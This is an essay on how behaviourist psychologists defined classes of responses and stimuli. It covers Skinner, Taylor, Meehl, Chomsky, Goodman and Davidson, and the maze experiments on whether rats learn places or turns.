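"Generic" means that stimuli and responses are classes. A physiologist who touches a dog's foot and sees the leg bend has observed one touch and one movement, and neither will recur exactly. A reflex is a relation between the class of such touches and the class of such movements. Skinner wrote much later, in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, that a reflex is not something one could observe on a given occasion.

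If we specify a response in every detail, we never see it twice. But if we count any twitch of the leg, we mix together events that depend on different things, and our measurements vary erratically. Skinner's rule was to adjust the level of detail until the relation between stimulus and response changes in an orderly way, for instance until it weakens along a smooth curve as the physiologist repeats the touch. Movements that fit the description at that level of detail count as the same response.

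The same rule applies to stimuli. Verplanck describes a dog that salivates when it sees a red triangle that has often come with food. If further tests show that any red object makes the dog salivate, and that triangles of other colours do not, then the stimulus was anything red rather than the red triangle in particular. The experimenter chooses the object but can learn which of its properties matter only from the dog's behaviour.

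Skinner meant the rule to be strict. In an extract in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34*, he says that a property cannot define a class until someone has demonstrated its "experimental reality", and that this excludes a great many everyday terms for behaviour. Suppose a psychologist counts how often rats "explore". He may get a tidy result, but somebody else may repeat the experiment with what another extract from the B. F. Skinner Foundation calls "another set of private defining properties". If one observer counts sniffing as exploring and the next does not, their results will differ even though the rats behaved alike.

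### Counting lever presses

When Skinner turned to lever pressing, he had to adapt the rule, because no stimulus makes a rat press a lever the way a cinder in the eye makes the lid close. In *The Behavior of Organisms* (1938; reissued by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), he called behaviour that a stimulus elicits "respondent" and behaviour with no detectable eliciting stimulus "operant". He said that "respondent" refers to an event before the behaviour and "operant" to an event after it.

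An operant has no eliciting stimulus, so the experimenter cannot measure how quickly or how strongly the animal responds to one. Skinner therefore measured an operant's strength by how often it occurs, and looked for orderly changes in that rate. One of his laws is that if a reinforcing stimulus, such as food, follows an operant, the operant's strength increases. Another is that if a rat has learned to press for food and the food stops, the strength of pressing declines, which he called extinction.

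For one extinction curve Skinner gave the equation N = K log t, where N is the number of presses since the food stopped, t is the time and K is a constant. If K is 60, time is in minutes and the logarithm is to base ten, the rat makes 60 presses by the tenth minute, and then about 18, 11 and 7 in the next three ten-minute periods. Now suppose (again with invented figures) that we separate the presses by paw:

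| Minutes since the food stopped | Left paw | Right paw | All presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 41 | 19 | 60 |
| 10–20 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| 20–30 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 30–40 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The total number of presses falls smoothly, while the count for each paw goes up and down, because the rat uses one paw less when it uses the other more. By Skinner's rule, the response is therefore a press with either paw. If the count for each paw had changed smoothly and the total had not, he would have had to recognise two responses.

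Under Verplanck's more general version of the test, two pieces of behaviour belong to one response class, however different they look, if either can replace the other without changing the form of the curves. Left-paw and right-paw movements can therefore both be bar presses. Skinner left it to physiologists to explain why they are interchangeable.

The test is only as strict as the standard of smoothness. Verplanck complains that Skinner drew some of his logarithmic curves as an "envelope" above the data, touching the record at certain points, so that every departure from the curve counted as a temporary dip below it. In one case Skinner admitted that the points of contact did not justify a curve of that form. An experimenter with this much freedom in drawing the curve can find order in more than one way of sorting the same presses. (Verplanck also argued that the laws which define a response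 cannot be tested by the responses they pick out.)

In daily laboratory work, behaviourists used a switch to count responses, so nobody had to judge what the rat was trying to do. When the lever went down, it closed a mercury contact, which moved a pen one step up a slowly moving chart. In the early apparatus, a slow press could make the contact chatter and register several times. Skinner added a device that prevented a second count within about a second, so two very quick presses would have counted as one.

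Skinner trusted the switch because he held that one can rarely define an operant by its form, precisely enough to count instances, until conditioning has sharpened it. The way the rat must act on the box to get food determines the form its behaviour will take. The experimenter therefore looks for the class among movements that have the effect that brings food, and can tell from the orderliness of the curve whether they form one.

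### Taylor on the data language

Skinner was unusually explicit about his data language, the vocabulary he permitted for reporting observations. Verplanck reports that he allowed ordinary English except for terms that implied a theory going beyond immediate observation, such as "try", "need", "intention" and "in order to".

Charles Taylor argued that behaviourists could not do their work in the language they professed. We can set out the argument in five steps:

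1. A mechanistic law may relate only kinds of event that we can identify without mentioning ends.
2. Behaviourists claim to meet this condition, because they claim to report movements.
3. In the laboratory they count lever presses and escapes, and the events they count under one heading often have no movement in common.
4. What these events have in common is a result, or the end for which the animal acted.
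5. Behaviourists therefore use ends to sort their evidence before they test any law against it.

The second step describes the official behaviourist position fairly. Ayers, summarising what behaviourists broadly agreed on, says their basic data were the physical movements of organisms, with their intensity, duration and rate, and changes in the environment. This description fits Watson and Hull best and doesn't fit Tolman at all.

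Skinner's own prose gives good support for the third step. In a passage that Verplanck cites as an example of sound data language, Skinner describes a rat lifting the front of its body, pressing and releasing the lever, reaching into the tray, seizing the pellet, withdrawing and eating. Only the first phrase describes bodily motion alone. The others involve the lever, the tray or the food, and a rat could seize a pellet with many different movements.

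The problem is in the fourth step, which allows presses to be classified by either their result or their end, while the conclusion requires that they be classified by their end. The two are different, since a brick that falls on the lever can close the switch without having a purpose. Skinner could therefore admit that he did not classify presses by movement and still deny that he had mentioned a purpose. He understood an operant as a class of behaviour with a common effect, which in this case is a closed switch.

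I think this answers the argument as stated. But Taylor has a further reply, because a trained rat, unlike the brick, tends to depress levers. Suppose a rat has only ever received food for pressing with its right paw, and we bandage that paw. If the rat at once uses its left paw or its nose, it is doing something that has never brought it food. *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior* makes the same objection to Skinner, who defined the operant to include all the ways of pressing the lever but did not explain how rewarding one of them could strengthen the others. A teleological law covers the new movements because they are what the situation requires for getting food.

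Skinner's law also covers substitute movements if we count all presses as one operant, but then it relies on the classification where Taylor's law relied on the end. How serious this is depends on how much the substitutes differ from the original movement. If a rat replaces a right-paw press only with movements much like it, physical similarity may explain the whole class. But if it goes straight to an unfamiliar movement that happens to work, we can describe the class physically only by what happens to the lever, and we still need to explain how the lever's going down comes to matter to the rat.

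Taylor also objected to the restriction on vocabulary. A psychologist who bars "in order to" from the record cannot report that a rat pressed the lever in order to get food, and so rules out purposive laws before seeing any evidence. Skinner's worry about private defining properties is a reasonable objection to careless uses of such words, but it is weaker where observers can agree on a test, such as moving the food supply from the lever to the chain and seeing whether the rat switches to the chain.

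### Whether operant psychology is itself teleological

Skinner kept "in order to" out of his records, yet he wrote that operant behaviour "is essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, the philosopher Jon Ringen (1976) examined this claim using Taylor's own account of goals. He concluded that the account gives the claim some fairly restricted support and makes clearer how operants differ from respondents. He also concluded that it undercuts Taylor's assertion that behaviourist research programmes share a mechanistic outlook.

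Pavlov's dog salivates because the bell has sounded, and would do so whether or not it did any good, so a psychologist can state the law without mentioning what salivating leads to. The law for lever pressing has to include what pressing leads to, because the rate of pressing depends on whether food follows. We expect the same dependence on consequences in behaviour directed at an end.

The support is limited because an operant law predicts behaviour from its past consequences. When the experimenter disconnects the lever, pressing no longer brings food, and on Taylor's original definition the rat should stop at once. But Skinner's extinction curves show that it goes on pressing at a declining rate. A defender of the teleological law can use Bennett's repair to say that the rat only gradually registers the change. Both laws then fit the slow decline, so extinction alone is not grounds for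 choosing between them.

Ringen's article did little to change Taylor's picture of Skinner. Morris (1997), in *Some Reflections on Contextualism, Mechanism, and Behavior Analysis*, cites Taylor's book as a source for the received view that Skinner's psychology was mechanistic. He says the view persisted even though Skinner and others denied that theirs was a stimulus-response psychology. Skinner's followers formally contested the label "mechanistic" in the 1980s, but some of them held that it was accurate.

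Howard Rachlin, one of Skinner's successors, accepted ends outright. In *Teleological behaviorism*, he distinguished two kinds of psychology. A psychology of efficient causes explains how an animal comes to perform a particular act by citing mechanisms inside the animal. A psychology of final causes explains why it performs the act by citing objects and goals outside it. Rachlin called the second kind "teleological behaviorism" and presented it as a development of Skinner's work.

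Rachlin nevertheless put Skinner in the first group, along with physiologists and most cognitive psychologists. This is surprising, since Skinner avoided inner mechanisms and looked for causes in the environment. It makes more sense once the food that followed earlier presses is seen as an efficient cause, in the ordinary sense of something that happens first. The goals Rachlin had in mind are also outside the animal, where anyone can observe them, so he could be a teleologist without giving up the behaviourist's demand for public data.

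## What must be settled before a law of behaviour can be tested

Skinner sorted responses by what they did to the apparatus, and Charles Taylor thought psychologists might have to sort them by their ends. Whichever rule a psychologist prefers, it has to meet some conditions if a law that relies on it is to face a real test. Four look reasonable:

- An observer can tell whether an event belongs to the class without assuming that the law is true.
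- The psychologist decides what belongs to the class before seeing the result.
- The class extends to new cases as well as the ones that suggested it.
- Observers who apply the rule separately agree.

Behaviourists suspected that purposive terms left too much to the observer's judgement. Their critics replied that the behaviourists themselves assumed their laws in advance and chose their classes of behaviour after the fact.

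### Is the law of effect circular?

Thorndike's law of effect depends on the word "satisfaction". He defined a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, warned that a critic could reduce this to "The animal does what it does because it does it". He admitted the parody was not quite fair, but he thought psychologists could usually discover what satisfies an animal only by seeing what it learns, in which case they could not also use the satisfaction to explain the learning.

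The psychologist Ernest Hilgard thought Thorndike's definition was not circular, since an animal can show what it seeks without learning anything new. That defence creates a problem for anyone who wants laws without ends, because "what the animal acts to attain" is very close to a description of its ends.

Skinner had no such defence, because he defined a reinforcing stimulus by its power to strengthen a response. Whenever an animal acts, something changes, if only the feeling in its muscles. If the response then becomes more frequent, a psychologist can always pick something that changed and call it the reinforcer. The claim that reinforcers strengthen responses would then be true whatever happened.

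Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, rejected some other definitions of reward. A psychologist can't ask a rat what it finds pleasant, nobody had found a physical property common to all rewards, and too little was known about the physiology of needs. So he kept Skinner's definition and tried to show that laws with real content could be built on it.

He imagined a Martian who knows nothing of hunger or pleasure watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right equally often, but after some trials it nearly always turns right. Turning right takes it towards a green wall and twists its body to the right. It also takes the rat into a box of knotty wood, nearer to the North Pole, nearer to a dynamo across the campus, and up to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one by one and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns.

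The Martian has now learned that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze. Meehl calls the seeds a "situational reinforcer", meaning that they strengthen at least one response. The Martian then tries them with lever pressing, chain pulling and marble rolling. He first has to check that rats can learn these responses, which he can do without mentioning reinforcement, by seeing whether experience of any kind strengthens them. If the seeds strengthen every response that rats can learn, they are "trans-situational".

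Meehl's Weak Law of Effect is the claim that all reinforcers are trans-situational. A psychologist could refute it by finding a stimulus that strengthens one response but not another that the animal is known to be able to learn. Meehl's Strong Law adds that animals learn only through such reinforcers, which could also be false.

This seems to me a good answer to the circularity charge, because one experiment provides the evidence that seeds are a reinforcer and the prediction is about a different experiment. But the answer needs a limit on how failures can be explained. Meehl doubts that anyone could train a famished cat to take some liver to a box on the far side of a room and then come back for its food. He doesn't count this against food as a reinforcer, because a stronger response interferes. That is reasonable if we have separate evidence of the stronger response, such as seeing the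 cat eat the liver. A psychologist who assumed a competing response every time a reinforcer failed would again be reasoning in a circle.

Meehl also assumes that we know what a response is, though he admits that defining the word presents "terrible difficulties". His test for reinforcers requires a second, different response. If we count a left-paw press and a right-paw press as two responses, a reinforcer can pass the test without the rat leaving the lever. The problem doesn't arise in his examples because nobody would confuse turning right in a maze with rolling a marble. Still, he can test the classification of reinforcers only because he has already classified responses.

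### Naming the stimulus after the response

Skinner extended his account to human speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). When a person looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner explains the remark as a response under the control of subtle properties of the painting. The linguist Noam Chomsky thought this explained nothing. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), he asked what Skinner would say if the person had instead said "Clashes with the wallpaper", "Tilted" or "Remember our camping trip last summer?"

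Skinner could only say that some other property of the painting had controlled the response. Since an object has as many properties as we have ways of describing it, he could always find one. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response," Chomsky wrote, and so we can't use the stimulus to predict the response. He made a similar objection to Skinner's view that a proper noun is a response under the control of a particular person or thing. Chomsky had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow" without ever having been stimulated by either.

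A behaviourist can reply that the first response only starts the inquiry. The experimenter who trained a dog to salivate at a red triangle also had to learn from the dog's responses that redness was what mattered, but could then predict how it would react to a red square. Similarly, we can write down which of twenty more paintings have the property that we think made the viewer say "Dutch", and then show him the paintings.

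Chomsky partly anticipates this reply when he says that we can't control which property of an object a person responds to, except in highly artificial cases. The viewer may say "Dutch" to one Vermeer and "Tilted" to the next. An experimenter who tells him to name only the country may get orderly results, but most of what people say about paintings isn't a response to such instructions.

The wider dispute over the review never really ended. Kenneth MacCorquodale published a rebuttal in 1970. Virués-Ortega (2006) writes in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner 45 years Later* that the many rejoinders had very little impact and that Chomsky had not answered them in detail. Palmer (2006) argues in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* that Chomsky's later comments show he badly misunderstood the place of Skinner's work in science. Even if Palmer is right, the point about the painting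 still applies to anyone who names the property only after hearing the response.

Psychologists can still look at results when they form their classes. Meehl distinguishes how scientists arrive at a concept from how they justify it, and allows them to arrive at it however they like, even through their own vague experiences of pleasure. Skinner's rule of adjusting a class until the curve is smooth is harmless for the same reason, provided that he then tests the adjusted class on new records.

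### Forty trials scored twice

An invented experiment shows what happens when a psychologist skips that step. She proposes that a tone that has often come before meals makes a rat seek food. She runs forty short trials, twenty with the tone and twenty in silence, and records the main thing the rat does in each.

| What the rat does | Tone (20 trials) | Silence (20 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Touches the lever or food tray | 7 | 8 |
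| Sniffs in a corner | 5 | 3 |
| Rears up on its hind legs | 5 | 2 |
| Grooms | 2 | 4 |
| Sits still | 1 | 3 |

Before the experiment, the researcher decided to count touching the lever or tray as seeking food. By that definition, the rat sought food 7 times with the tone and 8 times without it, so her prediction failed.

A colleague who sees the table tells her she chose the wrong class. He says that a rat sniffing in a corner is looking for crumbs and a rat rearing up is looking for food overhead, but touching the lever is just a habit. By his scoring, the rat sought food 10 times with the tone and 5 times without it, and these results fit the law very well.

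The colleague could have told a similarly plausible story about almost any results. Each trial goes into exactly one row, so both columns must add up to twenty. If the rat did one thing less often when the tone sounded, it must have done something else more often, and he could have counted that as seeking food. There are thirty ways to count some but not all of the five behaviours as seeking food. In this table, thirteen of them favour the law, thirteen go against it and four show no difference. At least one would have favoured the law unless the two columns had been identical, and even then he could have tried splitting a row, say into sniffing in the left corner and sniffing in the right. His score is no evidence for the law, because he would have found a favourable score even if the tone had no effect.

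Purposive words make this easier, since we can easily see almost anything a hungry rat does as a way of looking for food. But a psychologist can do the same with physical descriptions. If the colleague had proposed that the tone increases "movements of the head away from the lever", sniffing and rearing might both have qualified.

He may also be right about the rat. To find out, he should keep the same class of behaviour, sniffing and rearing, and run another forty trials. If the new scores are 6 with the tone and 7 without it, his version of the law has failed too.

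### Well-defined classes that support no law

A psychologist can define a class precisely, well before the experiment, and still learn nothing by using it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue.

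Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". But if all emeralds are grue, those first examined after the date will be blue, which nobody expects. Goodman called "green" projectible, unlike "grue", because the green emeralds we have seen give us reason to expect green ones in future.

We can do the same with behaviour. Call an event a "preeze" if it is a lever press before noon on Friday or a sneeze from then on. Suppose that presses have become more frequent all week when food followed them. Every preeze before Friday noon is a press, so the records equally support the law that preezes become more frequent when food follows them. If we projected that law, we would expect food to make rats sneeze more on Friday afternoon, but nothing that happened during the week is a reason to expect this.

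The class of preezes does surprisingly well on the conditions at the start of this section. We can identify a preeze without assuming any law, we have fixed the definition in advance, and any two observers with a clock will agree. The definition even lets us decide whether any new event is a preeze. So when we require a class to extend to new cases, we must require not only that we can classify them, but also that we can learn something about the unobserved members from the observed ones.

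Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, has a less exotic example. A hurricane that the *Times* reports on page 5 on Tuesday causes a catastrophe that the *Tribune* reports on page 13 on Wednesday. Anyone can check the page numbers, but it would be silly to look for a law connecting events on page 5 with events on page 13. (Jaegwon Kim later raised a related doubt about jade, a single name for two different minerals.)

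Goodman held that a class is projectible because people have often used it, or an equivalent class, in earlier predictions. People have long made predictions using "green", but not "grue". Purposive terms would also meet this standard, since people have always predicted what other people and their animals will do from what they want. But people can use a term mistakenly for a long time. Nagel observed that people before Newton also took falling bodies to be goal-directed.

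Meehl's reinforcers give better grounds for confidence, because psychologists have used them in new cases. Wild rats don't eat Purina Chow, a commercial laboratory feed, yet no animal psychologist hesitates to use food to strengthen a response that nobody has strengthened with food before. If the response doesn't become more frequent, the psychologist looks for a fault in the apparatus or the task, and hardly ever suspects the food. Meehl even thought that every non-toxic substance containing sugar would reinforce organisms "from rat to man". Cats, which can't taste sweetness, are a likely exception. Unlike a preeze, the class of reinforcers lets us make bold predictions and find out where they are wrong.

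### What agreement between observers is worth

Disagreement between laboratories ruined introspective psychology, so behaviourists had good reason to care whether observers agree. Observers can agree about what someone did without a physical definition of the behaviour, though behaviourists sometimes assumed they needed one. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher D. W. Hamlyn gives the example of posting a letter. People do it with many different movements, and nobody can set fixed criteria for which series of movements count. We have learned to recognise a varying range of movements as meeting a rough standard. Two people watching a postbox will still almost always agree about who has posted a letter.

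A high rate of agreement between observers can also arise by chance. Suppose two observers each score nine trials in ten as "seeking food", more or less at random. They will both say "seeking" on about 81 per cent of trials and "not seeking" on about 1 per cent, so they will agree on about 82 per cent whatever the rat does. An experimenter therefore has to check how far agreement exceeds the rate expected by chance.

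She also has to keep the observers from knowing when the tone sounded. If both know this and expect the tone to make the rat hungry, they may agree because they share the expectation. In that case they are assuming the law when they classify the behaviour. Having them score a silent film of the trials would largely prevent this.

### Are desires and actions too closely connected?

In the 1950s and early 1960s many philosophers thought that purposive classes had a defect that no experimental precaution could remove. Their argument began with Hume. Russell (1985), in *Is There Any Such Thing as a Social or Behavioural Science?*, explains that for Hume a cause and its effect are logically distinct. We can imagine a billiard ball staying still when another strikes it, and only experience teaches us that it will move.

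We find out that a rat wants food by seeing it do what gets food. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, whose argument Wilenius (1967) reports in *Epistemology and the Social Sciences*, held that features of the behaviour are our criteria for its purpose, and that nothing can cause its own criteria to occur. If he was right, "animals that want food do what gets them food" is like "bachelors are unmarried". We could never test it, because we would not say that an animal wanted food unless it did what gets food.

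Taylor replied by questioning the demand for separateness. In a passage that Wilenius quotes, Taylor says the usual idea of causation assumes that the evidence for any law comes in discrete units, each of which we can identify apart from its connection with the others. He held that teleological explanation requires us to reject part of this assumption.

His law about the rat shows why he needed to reject only part of it. The law's condition is that the rat has to press the lever to get food. We can't state this condition without mentioning pressing, so to this extent the condition and the behaviour are not separate. But an experimenter can check whether the condition holds before the rat moves, and the rat may then press or not. Mentioning an act in the condition doesn't guarantee that the act will happen, so the law can still turn out to be false.

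This deals with the rat's situation better than with its desire. A rat that has just eaten may sit beside a working lever and do nothing, so the law applies only to rats that have food as a goal. If pressing is our only evidence of that goal, von Wright's objection applies again. Meehl's Martian next discovered something like the evidence Taylor needs. On days when the rat's preference for the right-hand turn broke down, it often ate little or nothing when it reached the seeds. The best predictor of both was the time since it had last eaten in its cage. A psychologist can therefore use a rat's feeding schedule and its eating to judge whether it wants food before it has had a chance to press the lever.

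In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Davidson granted that descriptions of desires and actions may be logically connected. He denied that this prevents the desire from causing the action, because causal relations hold between events however we describe them. If A caused B, we can describe A as "the cause of B". The sentence "the cause of B caused B" is then true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Likewise, when we call an injury a burn, we already say something about its cause, but heat still caused the injury.

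He also thought the connection was looser than his opponents supposed. If wanting to turn on the light meant being certain to do whatever one believed would turn it on, the desire and the belief together would entail the action, just as "it was soluble in water and someone put it in water" entails "it dissolved". But desires also show in feelings and in other kinds of action, so no single action defines them.

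Davidson's positive argument concerns the word "because". A man may want to lose weight and believe that cycling will help, yet cycle to work only because his car has broken down. Losing weight is a reason for him to cycle, but it isn't why he does. Davidson saw no way to explain this difference unless an agent's reason for acting is a cause of the action. This matters for anyone who sorts behaviour by its ends, since the man would make the same movements and arrive at the same office if he were cycling to lose weight.

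Davidson's reply, however, only partly defends purposive laws. He agreed with Hume that wherever there is a cause there is a law, but held that the law need not use the words in which we first described the events. We can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law about rocks and windows. The laws behind human actions may classify events in neurological, chemical or physical terms, without referring to desires.

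Davidson also doubted that anyone could refine our rough generalisations about reasons into laws that predict accurately. What we afterwards call *the* reason for an action was often one consideration among many when the person acted, and we have no way to measure how strong each was. A psychologist who waits for the action before deciding which desire explains it will always find a suitable one, which is Chomsky's complaint in a new setting. By 1970 Davidson was arguing that no strict laws cover events described in psychological terms.

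The objection from logical connection fails, then, but the two replies to it differ on whether psychology can have strict laws about ends. Davidson shows that ends can be causes, but expects no such laws. Taylor allows for them, provided that psychologists have evidence of an animal's goal other than the act they want to explain.

### False laws and useless classifications

When a prediction fails, a psychologist can't tell from that one failure whether the law is false or the classification is useless. Suppose the woman with the forty trials gives up her idea about the tone but goes on counting touches of the lever and tray. If she finds that these become steadily more frequent the longer the rat has gone without food, then her class was good and only the law about the tone was false. If she had instead counted "things the rat does in even-numbered minutes", the law about the tone would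 still have failed, but so, presumably, would every other law she tried with that class.

We therefore have to judge a classification by how well it works in several laws. This is why Meehl's trans-situational test matters beyond the circularity dispute. If seeds strengthen turning, pressing, pulling and rolling, and water and mates do the same for rats deprived of them, then many generalisations hold for the class "reinforcer". Some exceptions would be little reason to abandon it. Meehl thought that if the Weak Law failed in places, psychologists could list the failures and look for a pattern in them.

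The way a law's terms are defined can also make it impossible for the law to fail a test. Chomsky put this to behaviourists as a dilemma. If everything an animal does counts as a response, nobody has shown that responses obey laws. If only what is lawfully connected to a stimulus counts, then responses are lawful by definition, and most of what the animal does isn't behaviour.

Choosing the second option isn't always a mistake. Meehl points out that physicists can define force as whatever accelerates a mass. If a physicist went to a séance and saw glasses really fly off the table, he would conclude that an unknown force had moved them, not that they had accelerated without one. The definition can't be refuted, but it becomes useful when experimenters discover the conditions under which forces arise, as Oersted did when he found that an electric current moves a compass needle. Skinner's narrow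 definition of a response needs the same kind of support. It has that support for rats pressing levers but, if Chomsky is right, not for people talking about paintings.

The same standard applies to classification by ends. If psychologists proposed that hungry rats always take the shortest path to food, and then saw a rat take a longer one, they would have reason to drop or amend that law, but not yet to stop classifying behaviour by its ends. They would have reason to stop if law after law about ends failed while laws about movements or results succeeded with the same animals. Even then, they would not have reason to stop if, as Denis Noble held, the dispute is conceptual and no series of experiments could decide it.

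## Experiments on what an animal has learned

Two classifications of the same behaviour can fit every trial an experimenter has recorded and still lead to opposite predictions about the next one. In a cross-shaped maze, for example, a rat always starts from the north arm, turns right at the centre and finds food at the end of the west arm. After a week it rarely makes a mistake. A psychologist who classifies behaviour by movement will say that the rat has learned to turn right, while one who classifies it by destination will say that the rat has learned to go to the west arm.

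On the test day the rat starts from the south arm instead. If "the same response" means the same turn, the rat should turn right, into the east arm. If it means going to the same place, the rat should turn left, into the west arm. Both psychologists can state their predictions before the trial, and anyone can see which arm the rat enters.

Gleitman (1963), in *Place-Learning*, wrote that psychologists had spent fifty years asking whether an animal in a maze learns a sequence of movements or some kind of map. It took them so long partly because they usually trained and tested rats on the same path, where both answers predict the same behaviour.

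### Running a maze by feel

Willard Small, who ran rats through a copy of the Hampton Court maze in 1901, concluded that they relied mostly on kinaesthesis, the feel of their own movements. According to Maier's *Principles of Animal Psychology* (1964), Small changed the sawdust on the floor so that the rats couldn't follow a scent, moved the light, and tested rats that were blind or had no whiskers, and none of this made much difference. Small also wrote of memory and images in his rats, but Leising and Blaisdell point out that later researchers mostly took up his remark that the practised movements were almost automatic.

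In Watson's 1907 experiments, one rat that was blind, could not smell and had no whiskers eventually learned the maze very accurately. Carr and Watson (1908) then looked for direct evidence of the movement sense by changing the length of the alleys after rats had learned the maze. The rats often ran headlong into the end walls of shortened alleys, and in lengthened alleys they tended to turn where the junctions used to be.

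This is good evidence that a practised rat runs a set distance and then turns without checking where it is, but weaker evidence that the rat has learned nothing else. Maier notes that Watson never removed all the outside senses from one rat at once. Watson had also found that rotating the whole maze 180 degrees confused sighted rats but not blind ones, so the sighted rats were presumably using something in the room.

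If a maze habit is a chain in which the feel of each movement sets off the next, a rat that can't feel its movements should get lost. In 1929 Karl Lashley and Josephine Ball cut pathways in the spinal cords of rats that had learned a maze, and the habit survived. Hunter (1929) objected that the maze required only alternate right and left turns, that the surgery might have spared some of the relevant fibres, and that the rats could have used other cues from the maze and its surroundings.

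D. A. Macfarlane, in *The Role of Kinaesthesis in Maze Learning* (1930), tested whether intact rats could follow a learned path using different movements. They first learned to swim through a flooded maze. When he put in a floor, so that they had to wade, they still took the correct path with little disturbance. Swimming and wading use the muscles differently, so by Watson's official definition of a response the rats were doing something new. The result counts heavily against that definition, but it doesn't show whether the rats had learned turns or places, because a rat can turn left whether it is swimming or wading.

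### Place against turn

Edward Tolman wanted experiments that would decide between these. Benbow Ritchie, who worked with him on several, later credited him in *Edward Chace Tolman* (1964) with being the first to see that psychologists must make purpose and knowledge "open to experimental treatment". Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish began a series of reports with *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), which they opened by admitting that earlier statements of Tolman's theory of expectancy had been rough and vague.

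The second report in the series compared two tasks in a cross-shaped maze. Jarid Goodman (2021) describes the design in *Place vs. Response Learning*. In both tasks, the rats sometimes started from one arm and sometimes from the opposite arm. In the place task, the food stayed in one arm, so a rat had to turn right from one start and left from the other. In the response task, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn always led to it.

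All eight rats in the place group learned within eight trials. None of the eight in the other group learned as quickly, and five of them still had not learned after 72 trials. Tolman and his colleagues concluded that rats can acquire both dispositions but that the disposition to orient towards the goal is "simpler and more primitive".

The numbers are small, but the difference is very large. However, the experiment compared how hard two tasks are, and neither task included the test from a new arm. A rat may find it hard to learn "always turn right" when the food keeps moving, yet rely on turns in an ordinary maze where the food stays in one place.

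The short-cut experiment came closer to testing what a rat does from a new position. Rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked it and offered eighteen new paths in different directions. Williams reports that 36 per cent of the rats took the path that led most directly to the food, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance. Tolman and his colleagues thought more would have done so after longer training.

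Their critics suggested that the rats might simply have run towards the only light in the room, a five-watt bulb six inches behind the goal box. If so, the stimulus-response law that a rat approaches the light covers even a path it has never taken. So "going to the same place" combines two classes of behaviour that need separating. A rat may head for one conspicuous object, or for a spot that it locates by its position among several objects.

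An experiment with the opposite result had the same ambiguity. Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman's, and Kenneth McCutchan trained rats from a single start in a plain room, with one reflecting disc just outside the maze. When they moved the disc to the other side of the room for the test, most of the rats ignored it and made their usual turn. But as Goodman observes, rats that followed the disc might also have been responding to a single stimulus. Later researchers therefore placed several objects around the maze, left them in place for the test, and started the rat from the opposite arm.

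### Why the experiments disagreed

In the 1950s, some laboratories found that rats learned places more readily than turns, and others found the opposite. Frank Restle reviewed the results in 1957 and concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues are available and are not by nature place learners or turn learners. The importance of each kind of cue depends on how much of it the situation supplies and on what the rat can sense. Restle said that more experiments to find out which kind of learner a rat is would be "fruitless". Most psychologists seem to have agreed, since few published on the question afterwards.

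Goodman's review shows that Restle's conclusion has held up well. Rats usually favour places when there is plenty to see around the maze, and turns when there is little. They learn places faster when trials are 30 seconds apart than when they are 15 to 30 minutes apart, but turn learning does better with the longer gaps. Stress makes rats more likely to favour turns, whether it comes from restraint or the smell of a predator.

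Tolman had anticipated much of this in his 1948 paper on cognitive maps, where he distinguished broad maps from narrow "strip-maps" that work for only one route. He expected strip-maps to result from brain damage, too few cues, too much repetition, or very strong motivation or frustration. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that the common reading of the paper as Tolman's farewell to behaviourism badly distorts it by interpreting it in light of later psychology.

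Psychologists can keep the classification under Restle's answer, because they can specify beforehand the conditions in which a rat will learn a place or a turn. They don't have to decide after each experiment what the rat had learned. If a psychologist predicts that rats will go to the same place in a room full of objects and make the same turn in a bare one, either half of the prediction could fail.

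The amount of training matters too. In the test from the opposite arm, most rats go to the old place after a little training but make the old turn after a lot. But some rats in water-filled mazes shift from turns to places instead, and in one study rats that had to do a second memory task during training did not shift at all.

Mark Packard and James McGaugh used this shift in *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place and Response Learning* (1996). They trained rats to run from one arm and gave each rat the opposite-arm test on days 8 and 16. Just before each test, they injected saline or lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, into the hippocampus or the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum.

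On the eighth day, most of the rats given saline went to the old place. Lidocaine in the hippocampus abolished this preference, while lidocaine in the caudate made no difference. By the sixteenth day, the saline rats were making the old turn. Lidocaine in the hippocampus no longer had an effect, but rats given lidocaine in the caudate went to the old place.

The rats that gave the last result had had as much training as the others. If practice had replaced place learning with turn learning, they would have had no knowledge of the place to fall back on. The heavily trained rats had evidently learned both the place and the turn, although an ordinary test showed only the turn.

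### What Taylor concluded from the mazes

Charles Taylor, writing before most of this brain research, judged that the evidence then available on how animals find their way seemed to point to the teleological view. A rat that has always turned right to reach food turns left when it starts from the opposite arm of the maze. Like the imagined rat with the bandaged paw, it makes a movement that has never brought it food there, as Taylor's law would lead us to expect.

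Taylor also relied on detour problems, in which an animal must take an indirect path to reach its goal. Animals improve at these with practice, and he thought the improvement looked more like coming to "see" the solution than like acquiring a connection. He warned against treating mazes as typical, since a maze is, in many important respects, not the most common kind of environment.

Behaviourists could say that a mechanistic theory would cover these cases in time, since behaviour is complex and psychology is young. Taylor replied that the complexity may be a sign that the theory is wrong, and that the appeal to youth begs the question. His first reply is fair when behaviourists add complications one at a time to rescue a law. His second is too hard on his opponents, because a young science may lack the right theory. In any case, he claimed only that the phenomena seem to point to purpose.

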